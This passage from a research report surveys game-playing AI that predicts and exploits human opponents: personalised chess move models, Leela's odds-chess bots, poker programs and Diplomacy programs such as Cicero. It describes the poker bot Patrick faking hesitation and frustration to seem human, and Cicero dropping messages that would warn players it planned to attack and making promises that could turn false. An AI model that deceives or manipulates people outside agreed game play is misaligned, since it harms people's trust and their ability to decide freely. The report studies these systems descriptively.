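Training the network on 1,000 games by one player made its predictions worse, probably because it memorised chance patterns in a small sample. Few people have played enough games to avoid this. Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done so, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025).

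Maia4All can adapt to a new player using about 20 games. It first trains Maia-2 on "prototype" players of varied strength who have long records, giving each a list of numbers that represents how that person plays. For a newcomer, it finds the most similar prototype, copies that player's numbers and adjusts them to fit the new games. The rest of the network stays fixed, so there is much less to learn from the small sample. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, while ordinary retraining of Maia-2 on 20 games barely improved it.

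Models have been harder to personalise to world-class players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adjusted Maia-2 in a similar way to 16 of them, including Fischer and Kasparov, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They argue that counting matched moves is a poor measure of style, because style lies in the general pattern of choices and one person may play the same position in several ways. They instead compare the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's. On that measure, adding search improved the imitation even though accuracy fell to 26.3%. They acknowledge that search may only have smoothed the distribution. A model that misses about three-quarters of a player's moves is of little use to an exploiter who needs to predict the next reply, even if it resembles the player overall.

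Recognising a player from their games is much easier than predicting their moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested their personal models of 400 players on 100 games by an unnamed member of the group, and the best-fitting model belonged to the right person 98.3% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Wang (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, identified players with 98% accuracy among thousands of candidates, using a network trained for identification.

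These figures could come from a small advantage in predicting each move. Suppose a personal model is right 55% of the time on its own player and 50% on anyone else. Over 3,000 moves, it would guess about 1,650 correctly for its own player and 1,500 for another, while chance typically shifts such totals by only about 27. A program choosing one move to exploit a player can't average over thousands of predictions. Identification also relied on players' habitual openings. With ten games and each side's first 15 moves excluded, accuracy fell to 11%, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

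The most useful result for an exploiter is that blunders alone identified the player 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than all moves together. People have characteristic mistakes, and the personal models gave these mistakes higher probabilities than the general Maia did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues wanted to find such mistakes to teach players to avoid them, and they distinguish this aim from exploiting opponents. They also note that someone could use a personal model to practise beating a particular rival.

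### Where the strongest players required search

Maia became worse at predicting people when it looked ahead, presumably because most people in fast games don't look far ahead. Elite players do, and Zhang and colleagues found that search improved Allie's predictions only for players rated about 2300 and above. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates the prediction of human moves from search. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small additional network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

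This reduced the negative log-likelihood by less than 1% between ratings of 2500 and 2600, by 4.3% between 2800 and 2900, and by 21.9% above 3000. At the highest level, in fast games (the only kind Maia-3 had trained on), the top guess was correct 66.1% of the time, up from 60.1%. Additional training data does not explain the gain, because when Carlson trained the same system on the same elite games without Stockfish's evaluations, it improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent.

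The improvement is of limited use for exploiting mistakes. When players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top choice, Matilda's score was 34.5% better than Maia-3's, but when they chose another move, it was 3.8% worse. Those other moves include all of the mistakes, along with many sound moves. Search mainly helped the system predict when a strong player would find the right move, which can help a program rule out traps that would fail but doesn't help it find effective ones.

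Matilda also gives each player a style vector, a list of 32 numbers learned from that person's games. Among players above 2500, the vector reduced the negative log-likelihood by a further 0.4% and left the share of correct top guesses at 62.8%. For beginners and club players the reduction was about 1.1%, and it was largest for the weakest. A new player's vector began to help after about 60 moves, or two games. It made predictions slightly worse when the player had less than ten seconds left, so whatever it captures seems to disappear under time pressure, and individual habits may be hard to exploit under stress.

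These gains are smaller than Maia4All's, but the two systems started from different models. Maia-2 uses only the current position, while Maia-3 also uses recent history, so it may already capture part of what makes the player distinctive.

The elite results come from few players, 105 of them rated above 3000. Carlson also had to remove many accounts that were declared computers or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts made 76% to 98% of the moves in the raw data above 3000, so a predictor trained on this unfiltered data would have learned mostly how engines play.

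### How a network plays badly on purpose

When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, it might fail to detect the danger, or it might detect the danger and predict the blunder anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones, then examined the network's internal activity while changing only the rating.

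Simple classifiers were trained to detect 172 chess concepts from the network's activity, such as whether an opposing piece threatens the queen. They were correct about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the player's rating. The activity still encoded the threat when the network predicted that the player would ignore it.

Next, the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. For the lowest ratings, the model then chose the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. The figure was still 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on the network's activity at the highest rating. But a layer trained on positions involving one concept generally did worse than the original layer on positions involving others. The 172 concepts describe only the current board, so the study doesn't establish whether the network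 still represents plans several moves long at low ratings.

One network can thus supply both the best reply and the mistake a weaker player is likely to make instead, and a trap exploits the difference between them. But the finding is about Maia-2, not beginners themselves. A real beginner may overlook a threat, while the network represents the threat and has learned how often people at that level fail to respond. The network's predictions can match beginners' moves in ordinary positions but differ from them in unusual ones.

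### Predictors for choices outside chess

A model that predicts chess moves can't predict bids in an auction. Marcel Binz and colleagues built a much more general predictor, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which some 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Given an experiment's instructions and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice.

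When Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in experiments it had been trained on, its negative log-likelihood averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychological models designed for the particular tasks. This corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64% instead of 57%. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did when a familiar task had a new cover story or an extra option, and on a type of logical reasoning problem that was not in its training data.

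Critics doubt that Centaur models the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could repeat back as many as 256 digits, while people manage about seven. An exploiter could tolerate this flaw, since it needs good predictions rather than a faithful theory of memory. A criticism from researchers at Zhejiang University is more troublesome. They replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order always to choose one particular option, and Centaur still tended to favour the answers people had given under the original instructions. Its high accuracy may therefore come partly from patterns in the recorded answers. An exploiter needs a model whose predictions respond to changes in the situation, because it makes such changes to influence what people do.

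Matrix games, such as rock-paper-scissors, are closer to the examples earlier in this report. Two players each choose an action, and a table gives the payoff to each. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 such games. A neural network predicted the choices better than the leading theories of how people reason about opponents. The data come from first encounters, before either player has learned anything about the other. Such a model could give an exploiter a reasonable starting guess, which a program that begins with equilibrium play lacks, but it would not show how people change once they start losing.

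### What a record leaves out

Lichess games show how people respond to moves that other people make. A trap that no ordinary player would set is rare or absent in these records, so predictions are least reliable where they would be most useful to an exploiter. Laboratory systems that steer people's choices have run into the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had 2,412 people play 7,483 live games against several versions of Allie and against Maia. These games don't show how well responses to such traps can be predicted, because Allie was designed to be an even match for each opponent. Its best version came within 49 rating points on average.

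Prediction errors also do more harm when a program searches for traps. Suppose a program compares 20 possible traps, and the opponent would find the good reply to each of them 60% of the time. Each trap would then win 53% of games, slightly less than the safe move's 55%. The program's estimates of how often the opponent finds the good reply are right on average but typically miss by ten points in either direction. If it picks the trap with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 41%, and the program will predict that it wins 61% of its games when it will actually win 53%. A test on recorded positions would not reveal the problem, because it averages over positions as they happened to arise, while a program that exploits errors selects the positions where its model predicts the highest chance of a mistake. Games against people are the only way to find out whether the traps improve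 results, and some chess engines now play such games from positions that are lost against perfect defence.

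## Matches: chess engines that win from lost positions

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. No one has proved that starting without a knight, rook or queen loses against perfect play, but strong players and engines evaluate these positions as lost. The stronger player can win only if the opponent makes mistakes.

A win at odds doesn't by itself prove that an engine exploits its opponent's errors. A better test compares two programs with the same handicap, one searching for the objectively best move and the other for the move most likely to cause an error. The minimax rule gives the first program little guidance, because every move loses against perfect replies. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman argues in the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has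 the higher expected result, which may depend on the opponent.

The volunteers who develop the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) have run a family of odds bots on Lichess since late 2023. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bots had played more than a million games by December 6, 2025, about 70% of them without a queen. The bots combine three techniques, which the developers added one at a time.

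### Contempt

The neural network in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Lc0's contempt setting, introduced in 2023, lets the operator enter a rating gap and shifts these estimates in favour of the stronger side. The shift is larger in unsettled positions than in nearly decided ones, so the program tends to choose complications. This setting changes the value of every position in the search, whereas the 1970s contempt factor affected only draw offers. It doesn't change which moves the network ranks first for searching, so the Lc0 project advised searching at least 10,000 positions per move.

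The Lc0 project first suggested a gap of 250 rating points for knight odds, but was using 450 by early 2024. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that in odds chess, maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the bot often has to give up more pawns to maintain it. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a typical case, where Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange even though this worsens its position.

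### Networks trained for a handicap

Contempt accounts for how weak the opponent is, but not for which mistakes the opponent will make. The second technique, further training, addresses this. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers continued training Leela's network on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. They have since trained networks for other handicaps, although some bots share a network.

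Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains the training procedure in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion started by Kaufman. A Leela network always plays the handicapped side against a human-like network. There were 100,000 games at first and 400,000 or more later. The new network learns from these games to play at odds with one colour and like a human with the other, which helps its search find moves that people are likely to miss. According to Kaufman, the first human-like networks included versions of Maia, which predicts human moves, and the developers later made their own.

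Two matches at knight odds give a rough measure of the improvement. Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024, with contempt alone, the bot lost to the grandmaster David Navara, with two wins, two draws and six losses. In December 2024, with a specialised network, it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. In the games at three minutes each plus two seconds per move, the bot scored one win, one draw and four losses against Navara, and six wins and four draws against Liang. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, but it includes only 24 games and two opponents.

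Komodo Dragon, an older engine, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, at 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. At the same speed, Leela's specialised network won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Marcogio9. The Lenderman match was unofficial, and the engines faced different opponents.

### Search-contempt, and why more search can hurt

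Before 2025, searching more positions improved the odds bots' play only up to a point, so the developers capped the search at about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) traced this limit to how the search treats the opponent.

An AlphaZero-style search shifts toward the opponent's best replies as it runs, so a longer search models a stronger opponent. Search-contempt searches the program's own moves as usual. At each of the opponent's turns, it searches normally for a set number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of those visits. It draws all later replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. The program can thus search its own options deeply while the modeled opponent keeps making the errors of a shallow search.

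The trap from the start of the report wins 80% of games after the natural reply and 35% after the good one. Suppose six of the first ten visits go to the natural reply and four to the good one. Search-contempt keeps this ratio and values the trap at 62%, above the safe move's 55%, so it plays the trap. An ordinary search soon shifts its visits to the good reply, which is better for the opponent. Once 950 of 1,000 visits have gone there, it values the trap at 37% and plays the safe move instead.

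Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: win percentage | Search-contempt: win percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43 | 36.76 |
| 800 | 35.25 | 57.81 |
| 20,000 | 25.40 | 81.73 |

With ordinary search, going from 800 positions to 20,000 made the program's results about ten percentage points worse. It calculated more accurately but won less often, because it was preparing for replies that its opponent would not find. Its play became more like that of the strongest engines in normal chess, which do worse at odds. With search-contempt, the additional search helped. The drop with ordinary search is the clearest evidence in the project that the bots exploit errors instead of merely waiting for them, since a change that improved play against a perfect opponent made the results worse. But Joshi doesn't identify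 the opponent or give the number of games. For games against people, the paper reports only that the bots gained about 150 rating points online, enough to lower an evenly matched player's expected score from 50% to about 30%.

The method can also make the program play a bad move. In one of Joshi's test games from the normal starting position, the program left a balanced position for one that its network rated at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 is even. The true value was −0.82, close to a certain loss. The shallow search went only five positions deep and missed the refutation. The program loses if its opponent sees the refutation, but has good chances otherwise.

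Later versions reduce this risk by using part of the search for ordinary calculation. Mcgowan says the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. Another change lets the bot search more positions once it is no longer objectively lost, when strong conventional play becomes useful again.

### Results against people

The most demanding test was held at a chess club in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Nineteen players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the bot played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew eight and lost five, according to the Lc0 project. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166 with FIDE, the international chess federation. A player starting with a full set of pieces would normally need a rating of about 2321 to match the bot's score against them.

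| Event | Bot's handicap | Time per player | Opponents | Bot's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, November 2025 | rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Online blitz since February 2025 | rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Nakamura match, mid-2025 | rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 |

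In Jerusalem, the bot won mostly through deep complications and seldom through its opponents' obvious blunders. Lichess calculates an accuracy score by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody with a score below 97% beat the bot at rook odds, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Typically the bot reduced its disadvantage gradually until the opponent made one serious error that brought the game close, then won through several smaller errors. The bot searches again after every move, so it doesn't need to predict a long chain of replies at the start.

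The queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026 used a larger handicap: the bot started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes per game, so the organisers added a second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, lost overall on the first day but won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best was Felix Xie, with 25 points to the bot's 32. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average.

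The next Lc0 challenge was at two-knight odds. Kacper Drozdowski, who had scored only around 30% at queen-for-knight odds, had already beaten the bot convincingly in test games at the new handicap.

### The clock, the prizes and the scorekeeper

Much of the evidence comes from blitz, in which even grandmasters overlook simple threats. In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the veteran chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such results prove little and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that errors are larger and more frequent in faster games, but replied that titled players rarely accept long games for modest prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

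Extra time helps the side receiving odds more, because that player only has to avoid mistakes. In early 2024, the Lc0 project estimated that its knight-odds bot played like a person with a FIDE rating of 2700 in blitz but 2630 in somewhat longer games. In games of one minute plus one second per move, the bot won 178, drew two and lost none. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played eight knight-odds games against it in January 2025, with an hour plus 30 seconds per move. He led 4 to 3 before the last game, according to the discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), so he at least drew the match.

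At rook odds, the bot's blitz results correspond to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. By Lc0's estimate, the usual difference in quality between blitz and long games is about 500 points, so only about 100 would be specific to odds chess. Either way, the Jerusalem games largely answer Whittington, because people with an extra rook and plenty of time still scored only 29%.

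Those players also had good reason to try, since the organisers paid for draws as well as wins. The setting ruled out computer help. Of the 17 rook-odds players, 12 were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest, which would make the bot's result more impressive. In 2026, by contrast, draws did little to help players win the prize, though they were easy to get because the bot would usually allow a repetition while far behind.

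Ordinary online games probably make the bots look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an outside analysis of public games on Lichess, suggests that people who consistently win stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Many also copy the bot's fast play even though they have time to think. The analyst guesses that these effects inflate the bot's apparent rating by a couple of hundred points.

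The developers report nearly all the match results. Kaufman runs most of the bots at home, tunes their settings and wrote the account of the 2026 challenge. The games are public, so anyone can check the scores, but the choice of which games to count is harder to check. None of these events randomly assigned players to an odds bot or an ordinary engine, so the results can't show how much of the bots' success against people comes from exploitation rather than Leela's general strength.

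### A weaker copy of itself?

A common objection is that the bots have no model of people and only model the opponent as a weaker copy of themselves. This is true of contempt, which uses only a rating gap. It also fairly describes search-contempt on its own, because the frozen replies come from a shallow search by the program's own network.

A result in Go suggests that relying on such a copy is risky. Researchers trained an adversary that reliably beats KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, but a novice on their team beat the adversary convincingly. According to their page *Human games*, the adversary had modelled the novice as a version of KataGo with almost no search. The adversary was also a poor Go player in general, so the wrong opponent model may not be the only reason it lost.

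The odds bots are different because their networks learned from games against imitations of people. When the search briefly examines the opponent's options, it starts from replies that a human-like network tended to play. Kaufman also chooses between new versions mainly by testing them against human-like networks. The objection is therefore half right, since the bots don't consult Maia during a game, but imitations of human play shaped the network they use.

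How much this matters is less clear, because some good odds tactics work against any weaker opponent. One forum user argued that the bot's tricky moves suit human opponents and would probably fail against engines. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, replied that avoiding exchanges helps against anyone, since trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. In Kaufman's tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against human-like programs, and those programs did about as well against the bots as people of the same strength. This suggests that the bots may be exploiting limited calculation more than anything peculiar to human psychology.

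The opponent model is also the same for everyone. In Jerusalem, the bot did better relative to ratings against titled players than against the whole field. According to Lc0, this is because the bot is set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at that handicap. If the opening goes badly, it settles for a draw by repetition, which a weaker player accepts but a stronger one declines. A model of the individual opponent could help the bot decide when to play on.

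People can exploit this habit in return. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, lost nine of 14 rook-odds games but drew the other five. In several of the draws, Restrepo locked the pawns together and moved the king back and forth while the bot could not break through. A player writing on Lichess describes adapting in another way, by staying calm, keeping the position simple and exchanging pieces.

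The bots also have no information about a player's feelings. Nakamura had already lost a knight-odds match 14 to 2. After many losses in the rook-odds match, he complained of being "on tilt", a poker term for playing badly out of frustration. Kaufman doubts that this explains the result, because both of Nakamura's wins came near the end. Even if frustration does help the bots, they don't choose moves to cause it.

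### Testing traps against Maia

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) gave strong chess engines an explicit model of weaker players and measured whether the engines set traps for them. The aim was to build engines that could work with weaker partners. In the study's tag-team chess, each side consists of a strong engine and the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. A coin toss before every move decides which of the two plays it. To do well, the strong engine therefore has to leave positions that its own partner can handle but the opposing Maia cannot.

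One of their programs, the "expector", considers who might make the next two moves, uses Maia to predict the weaker players' choices and picks the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, although the expector itself scored only 14% against Leela in normal chess.

The researchers also measured how much each move lowered the mover's chance of winning. The expector's moves lost 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. The Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21 points per move, and the Maia on the expector's team lost 3.37. The expector's team thus lost 0.21 points to the expector's weaker moves but gained 0.84 from the difference between the Maias. Part of that gain came from the expector helping its partner. To isolate the effect of tricking the opponent, the researchers looked at the opposing Maia's next move and found that the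 expector's choices made it 1.38 points worse, while Leela's had no such effect.

Programs designed for the 1900-level Maia also worked with the 1100-level one, but those designed for the 1100-level Maia did not always succeed when the weaker players were 1900-level Maias. The researchers suspect that these programs took more risks to set traps, which backfired when a better player saw through them.

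When the researchers weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100-level Maia, programs built for one of the two still lost when paired with the other. A model can therefore match an opponent's strength and still predict the wrong errors, which supports the odds developers' decision to train against human-like play. A wrong model may do less harm in ordinary odds chess, where the program has no partner to misjudge.

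Hamade and colleagues also tested the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, giving it only the general Maia nearest to each player's rating. With this approximate model, it lost most of its advantage and its median score against Leela's team fell to 53.3%, though it was still significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. These 23 opponents were networks trained on people's games, and no person played in any of the experiments.

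## Matches: poker and Diplomacy

An odds bot starts from a lost position, so it has to rely on its opponent's mistakes. Poker players start on equal terms, and the first programs to beat leading professionals did not try to predict how those particular professionals would play.

### Winning without an opponent model

Libratus played two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players can bet as many chips as they have. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how the program computed an outline strategy for the whole game and then worked out the details during play. It used no data from human play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands in 20 days against four top specialists. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed the program, it beat all four and won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

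The professionals had a good chance to find weaknesses in Libratus. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, Noam Brown recalls giving them a log each evening of the cards the program had held in every hand. Poker players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. Brown also describes professionals agonising for minutes over the program's "overbets", bets many times larger than the pot. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that a strong enough program will exploit human expectations, but Libratus had no model of those expectations, and people's poor responses to overbets were not why it chose them.

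*AI Holds the Better Hand*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that the most successful no-limit poker programs don't explicitly model their opponents. Michael Bowling, who worked on the restricted Nash response, told the magazine, "if they make mistakes, then what do I care?" In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player can only gain from an opponent's mistakes. Tuomas Sandholm acknowledged in the same article that such a program may win less from weak opponents than it could.

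In 2019 Brown and Sandholm extended the approach to six players with Pluribus, which they built with Facebook. One copy played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. Carnegie Mellon University describes a second experiment, in which the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* gives Pluribus's margins as 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. The first figure is adjusted for luck and has a standard error of 2.5, so it is just under two standard errors above zero. This is much weaker evidence than the Libratus match provides.

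Equilibrium play guarantees nothing when there are more than two players, so no one could have predicted from theory alone that Pluribus would win. Pluribus also had no information about its opponents' moods. *Rational AI* (2021), which reanalyses the hands Pluribus played, notes that it does not represent emotion.

### A program built to exploit

Paterson and Sanders (2025) argue in *Playing the Player* that a poker program should win as much as possible from its actual opponents, even if this makes it exploitable. Their program, Patrick, played 64,267 hands of six-player online poker against 7,159 people in January and February 2023, with blinds of one and two cents.

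Patrick starts from general rules of sound play. It sorts opponents into types by how many hands they play and how aggressively they bet. A "calling station", for example, calls too often and rarely raises or folds, so Patrick bets against this type even with fairly weak hands. Patrick also records each opponent's habits. If someone folds to a second bet 80% of the time, Patrick leans toward bluffing with a second bet, whatever cards it holds.

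Another part of the program estimates how Patrick's actions look to the opponent. Patrick may pause, as if facing a difficult decision, while holding the best possible hand. After several unlucky losses, it can play as if frustrated, or "on tilt", to seem human and less predictable. Paterson and Sanders don't report whether this tactic won any money.

Patrick has more trouble with its opponents' real emotions. Paterson and Sanders imagine a normally careful player, Bobby, who is in a foul mood after a reprimand at work and raises with a hand he would usually fold. Patrick relies on Bobby's record of careful play, folds the better hand and loses 12 big blinds. A model of a player's usual behaviour can be least accurate when the player is upset.

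In the real trial, Patrick won 13.8 big blinds per 100 hands before the poker site's fees. The fees took 10.8, leaving 3.0, and a rebate from the site raised the profit to 3.7. The total profit was $47.81.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 after adjusting for luck |
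| Patrick | 7,159 online players at the lowest stakes | 64,267 | 13.8 before fees, 3.7 after fees and rebate |

Paterson and Sanders compare Patrick's 3.0 with an average of −13.0 for the other players. Most of that loss comes from the fees. Whatever one player wins, other players lose, so if each pays about 10.8 in fees, they will lose about that much on average however well they play.

Luck also makes the results uncertain. Paterson and Sanders estimate that their results are accurate to within about 2 big blinds per 100 hands, but their data suggest a wider margin. Patrick's results over stretches of 10,000 hands differed by as much as 18 big blinds per 100 hands. If that is the gap between the best and worst of six separate stretches, the standard error for the whole trial is nearly 3. In that case, Patrick clearly beat its opponents, but its profit after fees is only about one standard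 error above zero.

The trial had no control, since no equilibrium program played the same people and Patrick did not play a comparison period with its exploiting modules switched off. Patrick also played only about 45 hands against each opponent on average, so it could not have learned much about most of them individually. Much of its profit probably came from sound general play and knowledge of common types of player.

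The hand that Paterson and Sanders analyse in most detail has the same problem. Patrick holds three nines and makes a large raise, so that a reckless opponent will have too much at stake to fold. The opponent bets everything on the next card and loses. This fits Patrick's model of the player, but a large raise with three nines is also good play against almost anyone.

### Whether exploiting beats equilibrium play

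Paterson and Sanders argue that equilibrium programs fail to profit from opponents' predictable habits, and they question the evidence for those programs. They say the professionals who faced Libratus risked none of their own money, so they had reason to gamble once they fell behind. They also point out that Pluribus lost chips before the adjustment for luck, which they describe as a score for following the program's own ideal strategy.

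Paterson and Sanders describe the method, AIVAT, incorrectly. It subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand. These corrections average zero in the long run, so AIVAT estimates the same win rate with less noise. Patrick's swings show why this is useful over 10,000 hands. Paterson and Sanders also say the Libratus match lasted 10,000 hands, when it lasted 120,000. Their point about incentives has some merit, although the professionals who played Pluribus shared $50,000 based on how well they did.

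An opponent can't mislead an equilibrium player by pretending to have a habit. Patrick has not been seriously tested against opponents who try this. It played a format that moves people to a new table whenever they fold, so they had little time to study it. Exploitation gains the most against weak players and is riskiest against experts, so the records of Libratus and Patrick don't contradict each other. Murgoci and colleagues suggest also using programs that exploit weak play as training tools, to show people the flaws in their own strategies and their opponents'.

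### Why self-play is not enough in Diplomacy

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play may have been enough for Pluribus because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate. Diplomacy offers many. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. On each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's attack, but nothing forces players to keep their promises.

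A program that learns only from copies of itself may settle on ways of cooperating that no person uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since such a program would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The same problem arises in no-press Diplomacy, where players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. DORA, a program trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game against people, it averaged 13% of the points, slightly less than an equal share of 14.3%.

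### Planning that stays close to human play

Human-regularised planning begins with a model of human play, trained on recorded games. It then assumes that players choose an action a with probability proportional to

h(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

Here h(a) is the probability that the human model assigns to action a, u(a) is the action's expected payoff, and λ sets how closely play follows the model. Players do what people usually do when λ is large, because payoffs then hardly matter, and nearly always choose the action with the highest payoff when λ is small.

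Suppose a player can either support an ally or attack them. In this invented position, people support the ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but supporting has an expected payoff of 0.20 and attacking 0.30. When λ is 0.1, the two weights are

0.8 · e² ≈ 5.91 for supporting and 0.2 · e³ ≈ 4.02 for attacking,

so the player attacks 40% of the time. When λ is 0.01, the same difference in payoff counts for far more, and the player attacks 99.98% of the time.

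Each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, so the program repeats the calculation for all the players, adjusting each one's predicted choices to the others', and averages the results. In this method, players who depart from the model do so to help themselves, whereas in the restricted Nash response they do so to hurt the program. Self-interest is the more sensible assumption in a game where two players can both gain.

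Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used this method in Diplodocus, a program for no-press Diplomacy. During most of the game, it models opponents with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chooses its own moves with λ set to 0.0001. Its simulated opponents therefore follow human habits to varying degrees, while the program itself departs from those habits whenever another move scores better.

The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. They also entered DORA and BRBot, which was trained to play a best response to the human model. The table includes results from separate games among programs. The margins are one standard error.

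| Program | Average score against people | Average score against programs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 13% ± 1% |

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 50 games per program are too few to tell whether Diplodocus or BRBot plays better against people, though games among programs do show a difference. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to imitate people makes bad moves more often than people do, so BRBot learns to profit from mistakes that real opponents seldom make.

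### How Cicero tied its words to its plans

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and came second among the 19 who played at least five.

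Cicero chose its moves with a version of human-regularised planning and wrote its messages with a language model. The researchers connected the two through "intents", sets of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing. To train the language model, they labelled each message in a large collection of human games with the moves it implied. Another model, trained only on exchanges in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, inferred these moves.

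The planner gave the language model the move Cicero intended to make and a move for the message's recipient. The recipient's move was the best one for Cicero among those the recipient was reasonably likely to play. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, for instance, the language model might write a message asking the ally for support there. Experts judged 93% of a sample of messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version given the board but not the plan.

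Cicero then used filters to remove messages that were nonsense or contradicted its plan. Another filter estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and removed messages that would leave Cicero worse off, such as a warning to a player it planned to attack. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise that was truthful when Cicero made it could become false before the turn ended.

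Cicero used predictions about people to choose its moves and its requests. But it considered the effect of its words only on the current turn and did not plan how a conversation might build or damage a relationship over the game.

### More tactics than persuasion

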